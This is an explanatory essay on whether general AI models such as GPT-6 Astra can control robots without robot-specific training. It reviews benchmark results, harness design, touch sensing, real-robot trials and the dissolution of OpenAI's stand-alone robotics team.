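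GR00T 2 is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because adding video without touch made the robot better at physical tasks. Video can show where to hold a part, which way to turn it and what should happen next. But GR00T 2 also trained on tens of thousands of hours of data from grippers and robots, and Yi reports that a robot still needs some general movement data of its own before it can use human demonstrations.

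π0.7 is a harder case for Brooks. It peels vegetables, folds laundry and makes espresso, yet its inputs are camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, with no readings from touch sensors. Joint positions do give a rough sense of contact. If the gripper tries to close completely and stops seven centimetres apart, there is probably something between its fingers. They reveal much less about whether that thing is starting to slip. π0.7 also works with simple two-fingered grippers, whereas Brooks was writing about human-like hands, which have many more ways to hold an object and to drop it.

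Developers could measure what touch adds by training two copies of a model on the same recordings, with the touch readings removed for one copy. The recordings would be fairly cheap to make if people did ordinary work using hand-held grippers with pressure sensors in the fingertips. The two copies might do equally well at stacking dry plates, where a camera shows nearly everything that matters. Handling a thin wet glass would be a better test, because the first small slip may not be visible.

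## Can a general model control a robot without being trained on robots?

GR00T 2 and π0.7 learned movement from recordings of robots and human hands. During 2026, several groups skipped that training and connected a general model directly to a robot. At first this hardly worked. Anthropic's researchers tried it in July on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. According to Zhang and colleagues, full success rates stayed between 0% and 5.5%, although the models made progress on the separate steps of each task.

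OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a different simulated test, RoboDojo, and it succeeded 22.48% of the time. That score is low, but all 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard scored lower. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded 0.88% of the time with the same harness.

### How Astra moves an arm

RoboDojo has 42 tabletop tasks for a pair of robot arms. At each turn, Astra receives an instruction (for example, to pick up some scissors), pictures from a head camera and a camera on each wrist, and the position, angle and opening of both grippers. It must reply with a command either to give up or to set a new target for either gripper in metres and degrees, such as a height of 0.78 metres, leaving everything else unchanged.

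Ordinary software with no learned parts then works out how the joints should turn and carries out the movement. On the next turn, Astra receives new pictures and is told how far the gripper ended up from its target. If the arm can't reach the target, Astra gets an error message and the robot stays still. Astra has up to 100 turns. The harness keeps pictures from only the last two turns, but it keeps all the text, including Astra's notes explaining each movement.

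Voyager could call a ready-made function to dig up a block in Minecraft, but this harness has no command for picking something up. It also doesn't supply depth measurements or object locations, so Astra has to estimate every position from the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, for 2,100 attempts in all. The table gives success rates for Astra, GPT-5.5 and three of the specialised policies:

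| Model | Average | Changed scenes | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| DM0.5 | 19.3% | 11.0% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.1% |
| G0.5 | 14.9% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 32.3% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Astra's lead depends on the last column, the tasks with open instructions. On the average of the other four groups, DM0.5 is ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. The tasks with open instructions have no demonstrations of their own, so the specialised policies had nothing to imitate there (Joint Research Team, 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*). The result is therefore better evidence that a general model can attempt tasks nobody has demonstrated than that it handles objects better.

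The individual tasks mostly fit this reading. Astra completed an equation with the right block in 40% of attempts, while no specialised policy ever did. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for G0.5, and in one attempt it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. In a mahjong task, it picked out the tile that matched the opponent's play but never completed the task in 50 attempts.

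The results for folding clothes fit less well with a simple division between meaning and movement. Astra scored 76 out of 100, including credit for partial progress, while the best of the four leading specialised policies scored 58. Cloth is hard to simulate and hard to describe, so under that division the specialised policies should have scored higher. Perhaps Astra did well because cloth stays where the gripper leaves it and an error of a centimetre does little harm.

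The comparison with the 40 policies isn't quite fair. Astra received a short description of each task and the stages that earn partial credit, which Zhang and colleagues took from RoboDojo's wiki. The specialised policies did not get this text. GPT-5.5 also received it and still failed almost everywhere, so the text alone can't explain Astra's score, though a more capable model may have made better use of it. On the other hand, the specialised policies had the advantage of training on robot data.

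### Correcting mistakes during an attempt

Zhang and colleagues also interfered with the cameras and controls on eight pickup tasks that Astra could already do. Astra succeeded on all eight when they turned every picture upside down, on six when they mirrored the pictures, and on four when they reversed the sign of every coordinate.

In one of the reversed runs, Astra moved the arm towards the scissors and received a picture of the near edge of the table. It wrote that it had forward and back the wrong way round, changed direction, and eventually lifted the scissors. This is sensorimotor experience on a very small scale, and Astra keeps what it learned only until the attempt ends, because the network doesn't change. Astra may have had a hint, because the description of the command listed the reversed limits.

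### Do demonstrations help?

Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one successful run of the task it was attempting, with the objects in different places, and its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. When they described the run in prose instead, the rate fell to 12.9%. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that suited the other arrangement, but they didn't test this.

Zhou and colleagues got a more encouraging result on five difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, with 50 attempts under each condition. Astra succeeded 64% of the time without a demonstration and 46% when given only the first and last pictures of one. It succeeded 78% of the time with written steps, and 86% with written steps, pictures and recorded movements together. When a bowl was inside a drawer, Astra identified the right bowl from pictures alone, but the cabinet blocked the arm. The written steps helped it choose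 a workable approach.

The Joint Research Team went much further by having Astra study all the available demonstrations of a task before the test and write itself a package of instructions, sample movements, reference pictures and small programs. The team also allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. With both kinds of help, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo rose to 81.9%.

The extra steps seem to account for more of this than the demonstrations. In a separate comparison at the normal step limit, the package raised success from 15.6% to 29.7%, while extending the limit roughly tripled the success rate. Astra often detects that a grasp has missed and tries again, so the normal limit cuts off many attempts that would have succeeded. However, the result is no longer zero-shot, and it isn't comparable with the leaderboard, where the other policies had the normal number of steps.

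Astra did worst on the open instructions in this test, although that group had given it its lead in September. The group had no demonstrations to study, and a package from the other groups transferred poorly to it. More steps also can't undo every mistake. Early in one attempt, Astra tipped over a cup of liquid. It set the cup upright and went on pouring, but the spill had already made success impossible.

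### How much depends on the harness?

Astra's score also depends heavily on how it gives its commands. The Joint Research Team found that it succeeded 9.7% of the time when it had to specify the angle of every joint, 15.6% when it named positions for the gripper, and 18.1% when it used directions and distances, such as moving left by a few centimetres. Training on text might explain this order, because people describe movements by direction far more often than by joint angle. Directions are also easier to check against a picture, which could explain it too.

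In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) let Astra write short programs to control the robot. A program can lower the gripper, check whether it has closed on something, and try again if it hasn't, so Astra doesn't have to request each movement separately and wait for new pictures. Using these programs and a small library of geometric functions that the researchers wrote, Astra succeeded on 51.6% of RoboDojo attempts, 2.3 times its rate under direct control. It used no demonstrations and no specialised policy. By then, the best entry on the public leaderboard had reached about 32%, so Astra's first score would no longer have led.

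A harness can also limit a model's performance by deleting old pictures. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) instead kept a regular sample of pictures from the whole attempt. They used RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require the robot to count its actions, keep track of hidden objects or repeat a movement from a video. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, compared with 60.8% for the best specialised policy on the leaderboard. Human players had scored 90.5%, but they only chose skills from a menu for the simulator to carry out.

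Astra's failures on RoboMME were mostly physical or procedural. One task is to press a button just as a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the second time. Astra failed 23 of 50 attempts, and in 12 of those failures its fingertips accidentally pressed the button while moving into position above it.

### Sharing the work with a specialised policy

A general model can also supervise a robot policy instead of replacing it. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot's team, 2026), the robot policy π0.5 proposed a series of movements, which Astra could accept or correct. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts, while Astra alone succeeded in 13. About 86% of the movements came from π0.5. The difference was larger with simulated five-fingered hands, where Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, π0.5 alone 44.2, and the two together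 61.6.

Checking the movements seems to matter more than setting subgoals. When the Joint Research Team had Astra set the next subgoal and let π0.5 carry it out unchecked, the success rate was 5.8%, slightly below the 6.9% of π0.5 alone. When Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time, the success rate rose to 25.8%.

A specialised policy is less useful when its training doesn't fit the task. On ten tasks from RoboLab, mostly picking up the right object and putting it in the right place, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and π0.5 in 18. Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 46, so π0.5's assistance did not help. The advantage was smaller but still large in an NVIDIA simulation study cited by Fortune, where an agent built on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time and the best specialised model 51% (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*).

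### Awkward shapes and the sense of touch

Picking up the right object tests understanding as much as movement, so Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion, which combines simple instructions with awkward movements. For example, the robot has to turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening, or stand a book upright in a slot. Astra succeeded in 4 of 36 scenes without demonstrations and in half of them with demonstrations.

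Poor judgment of distance explains part of this weakness. In three examples, Astra's depth estimates were off by 2 to 4 centimetres on average, enough to knock over a wine glass. On four tasks from LIBERO-Plus, giving Astra exact depth maps raised its success rate from 47.5% to 67.5%. It still failed 32.5% of the time, so many failures had another cause.

One such cause is that Astra often doesn't anticipate how one movement will affect the next. When told to open a drawer and put a bowl inside, it opened the drawer, which then blocked its way to the bowl. A good world model would have predicted this. Astra could presumably explain that an open drawer sticks out, but it didn't use that knowledge when it chose the movement.

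Zhou and colleagues also measured what touch adds. They gave Astra five tasks that involve contact, such as putting a bottle on a shelf, and ran 100 attempts under each condition:

| What Astra received | Success |
|---|---|
| Camera pictures | 14% |
| Touch readings without pictures | 16% |
| Pictures, and touch readings as images | 30% |
| Pictures, and touch readings as written forces | 50% |
| Pictures, and touch readings in both forms | 48% |

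Touch therefore made a large difference, as Brooks would expect. The same sensors helped more when software wrote the forces out as numbers, so text can evidently carry information about touch to a model that can use it. But a sensor had to press against the bottle first, and half the attempts failed even with the written forces.

### What happened on real robots?

Zhang and colleagues meant to repeat their test on real robot arms but stopped because Astra kept giving unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they recorded, only one, at stacking bowls, fully succeeded. They also mention stronger early results from Robocurve and another group, but those came from small sets of selected tasks.

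Zhou and colleagues completed a small trial on a two-armed robot, with five attempts at each task:

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put down a small block in the right place | 5 | 5 |
| Pick up a mango with a peach in the way | 0 | 3 |
| Insert a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 | 4 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 | 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 | 3 |
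| Total out of 25 | 10 | 20 |

The mango was too long for the gripper to grasp lengthwise, so Astra had to turn the gripper and approach at an angle. Without a demonstration, it often tried to grasp the mango the wrong way or ran into the peach. In the block task, it sometimes turned the wrist as far as the joint allowed, leaving no room for the next movement. While rearranging the shelf, it once knocked the shelf over.

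One demonstration doubled the overall success rate, which conflicts with the drop Zhang and colleagues found in simulation. The demonstration in the real trial may have been more useful because it showed a strategy, such as tipping the cup instead of reaching inside. In one attempt, Astra poured out two objects at once, which the demonstration had not shown. With only 25 attempts per condition, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

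The Joint Research Team tested Astra on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid, without demonstrations. People wrote instructions about each robot's limits and cameras, and sometimes about where to grasp. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up rigid objects and put them down, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm. Most of the work of clearing plates from a table would be the kind of task it does well, though handling a thin wine glass might not be.

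The team also found that repeated attempts can overheat a real robot. A robot hand strained against objects until it reached 62°C, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. In simulation, making ten times as many attempts only takes more computing time.

Astra sometimes used its cameras cleverly. While one arm held a flower above a vase, that arm's camera showed only the stem. Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. A single-armed robot had no second wrist camera and dropped the flower beside the vase. The Joint Research Team points out that human operators rarely demonstrate this move because they can see the scene directly.

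### Nearly three hours for 30 seconds of walking

Galbot's team also asked Astra to guide a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course. One run of 30 seconds took 250 calls to the model, and each call took 39.86 seconds on average:

- 250 calls × 39.86 seconds = 9,965 seconds, or about 2.8 hours
- 9,965 seconds ÷ 30 seconds of movement ≈ 332

Astra therefore needed more than five minutes of computing for each second of walking. The simulator paused during every call, which a real robot can't do. A person who stumbles has less than a second to recover, so a model that controlled balance this way would have to be hundreds of times faster. Even with the pauses, none of the five attempts reached the end of the course.

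Astra did better when other software kept the robot upright. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, Astra only chose when to turn, walk and stop, while the manufacturer's controller moved the legs. All three attempts succeeded, according to the Joint Research Team. In a separate object-handling test on the same robot, one attempt took over an hour, and Astra spent about 90% of the time deliberating.

Tabletop work is less demanding but still slow. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an average RoboDojo attempt took 28 minutes, more than ten times as long as with a family of specialised policies. Attempts at the extended version of RoboDojo averaged more than three hours. The cost varies more. Jedlicki and colleagues paid about $0.39 for each RoboMME attempt.

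A model can avoid the delay by writing a program that controls the robot at full speed without it. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program for two simulated robot hands playing a piano. The program sent commands to 45 joints 20 times a second. After each practice run, Astra received feedback on which keys had sounded and revised the program. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines the fraction of played notes that were correct with the fraction of the piece that was played. A perfect performance has an F1 of 1. A two-handed version of "Twinkle" reached 0.90 after 33 runs, slightly above the 0.89 for a recording from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. An excerpt from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.60 after 150 runs.

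Here, practice changed the program, not the model. Astra's general knowledge seems to have greatly reduced the practice it needed compared with the game-playing agents, but it still needed feedback from the sound it produced. The program worked best on the kind of music used in practice, scoring 0.90 on an unfamiliar scale in C major and 0.56 on one in D major.

Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) cites Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that large language models run on distant servers, so a robot that depends on one needs a constant connection. He still sees a place for small, specialised models on the robot's own computer.

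### Why was Astra so much better than GPT-5.5?

The harness can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 used the same one. Finer movements don't seem to explain all of it either. Jedlicki and colleagues ran a version of RoboMME in which the model chooses a skill and points to an object, and the simulator does the rest. Astra succeeded 77.8% of the time and the much older GPT-4o 30.8%. More frequent pictures and a corrected instruction then raised Astra's rate to 92.3%, but GPT-4o's by only about one percentage point. Neither model had to control the arm, so most of this gap must come from following events in the pictures, remembering them and choosing what to do.

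Better use of pictures is therefore probably part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning on other long tasks could also have taught Astra to check results and try again, which would help with a robot as well as with a computer program. Its training may also have included material about robots. OpenAI's public summary of the training data does not rule this out. OpenAI had a robotics team while it was developing Astra, so it could have added such data, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

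If Astra had trained on millions of robot movements, its success would be much weaker evidence of what general training can provide. But its results fit that possibility rather poorly, because that much data should have helped it insert tubes and build towers. Astra almost never managed either task, though the specialised policies learned both from demonstrations. It could still have trained on a smaller amount of robot data, or on simulator data that taught it how coordinates relate to pictures.

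### How could an experiment isolate text?

None of these studies used a text-only model. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that came closer, in which GPT-4 planned a gripper's path in 30 tasks while separate programs located the objects in the pictures. But some versions of GPT-4 also learned from images, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning from text.

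A clean test would compare two models with the same design, training text and computing power, only one of which was also trained on images and video. Developers would remove robot records, including written ones, from both models' training data. Separate software would then turn the camera view into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and angles, and both models would receive only this list. The list would have to leave out hints, such as where to grip a glass. Any difference in performance would then come from what one model had learned from images and video. Giving that model the live camera images in a second run would show how much they add.

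This would measure what pictures add to text. To measure what text adds, developers would also need a model trained on the same images and video but only enough text to follow instructions. If it moved the arm as skillfully as the other models but put the laptop in the sink, their judgment about objects would be coming from text. If it also failed to get a bar through a narrow opening, text might be contributing to their spatial reasoning as well.

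The number of attempts need not be a problem. With 2,100 attempts per model and success rates near 22%, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√(2 × 0.22 × 0.78 / 2,100) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. A gap of more than about 2.6 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance, although this treats the attempts as independent when 50 of them share each task.

The main obstacle is that the models would have to be very capable. GPT-5.5 failed more than 99% of its attempts, and comparing two models that fail almost every time wouldn't show what pictures contribute. Only a few companies could afford to train several models near Astra's level, and none of them has a strong commercial reason to leave the pictures out.

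### OpenAI's second robotics team

OpenAI had already acted on these results. It closed its first robotics team in 2020 for lack of robot data, then began hiring for a new one in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024), which relayed a Forbes report. It then planned to supply models to robot makers such as Figure, in which its start-up fund had invested, rather than compete with them.

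That plan ended when Figure left the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own AI, and OpenAI began work on a humanoid robot. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in January 2025, with the goal of making general-purpose robots that would also help it reach AGI. Kalinowski, who had been building up the robotics organisation, left OpenAI in March 2026, as Marx (2026) reported for NPR.

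In November 2026, OpenAI broke up the stand-alone team. The researchers joined its main research group under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applied teams joined Greg Brockman's organisation. OpenAI told Shao that its researchers began the year expecting to build robot models on Sora, its video generator, because a program that makes realistic videos has to capture something about how the physical world works. They changed their minds when general models such as Astra turned out to work on robots directly. OpenAI says it is still developing the humanoid and hopes to show it in 2027.

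This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI also needed to save money. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the latest quarter, and Sam Altman had told staff to give up "side quests", including Sora. The experiments support using a general model to decide what a robot should do and to direct slow movements. They don't show that such a model can replace fast control, which OpenAI will still need to keep a humanoid balanced.

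Shi told Shao he takes the change as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, robotics is another use for general intelligence, like programming or legal work. Many robotics companies have raised billions of dollars on the opposite assumption, that robots need their own AI.

The heads of two robotics companies dispute that general models have settled the matter, Infobae reports. Pete Florence of Generalist says it isn't clear that any current model will dominate robotics in the long run. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who heads Walden Robotics, argues that robotics companies, unlike the AI laboratories, already have robots working in places such as factories, and have the experience and data that come from them.

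Both have a commercial interest in saying so, but the hardware trials give Tedrake's argument some support. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a single demonstration doubled Astra's success rate, and the Joint Research Team found that demonstrations for new tasks on real robots are often expensive or unavailable. A company with robots in factories could collect demonstrations during ordinary work and use them either to guide a general model or to train its own.
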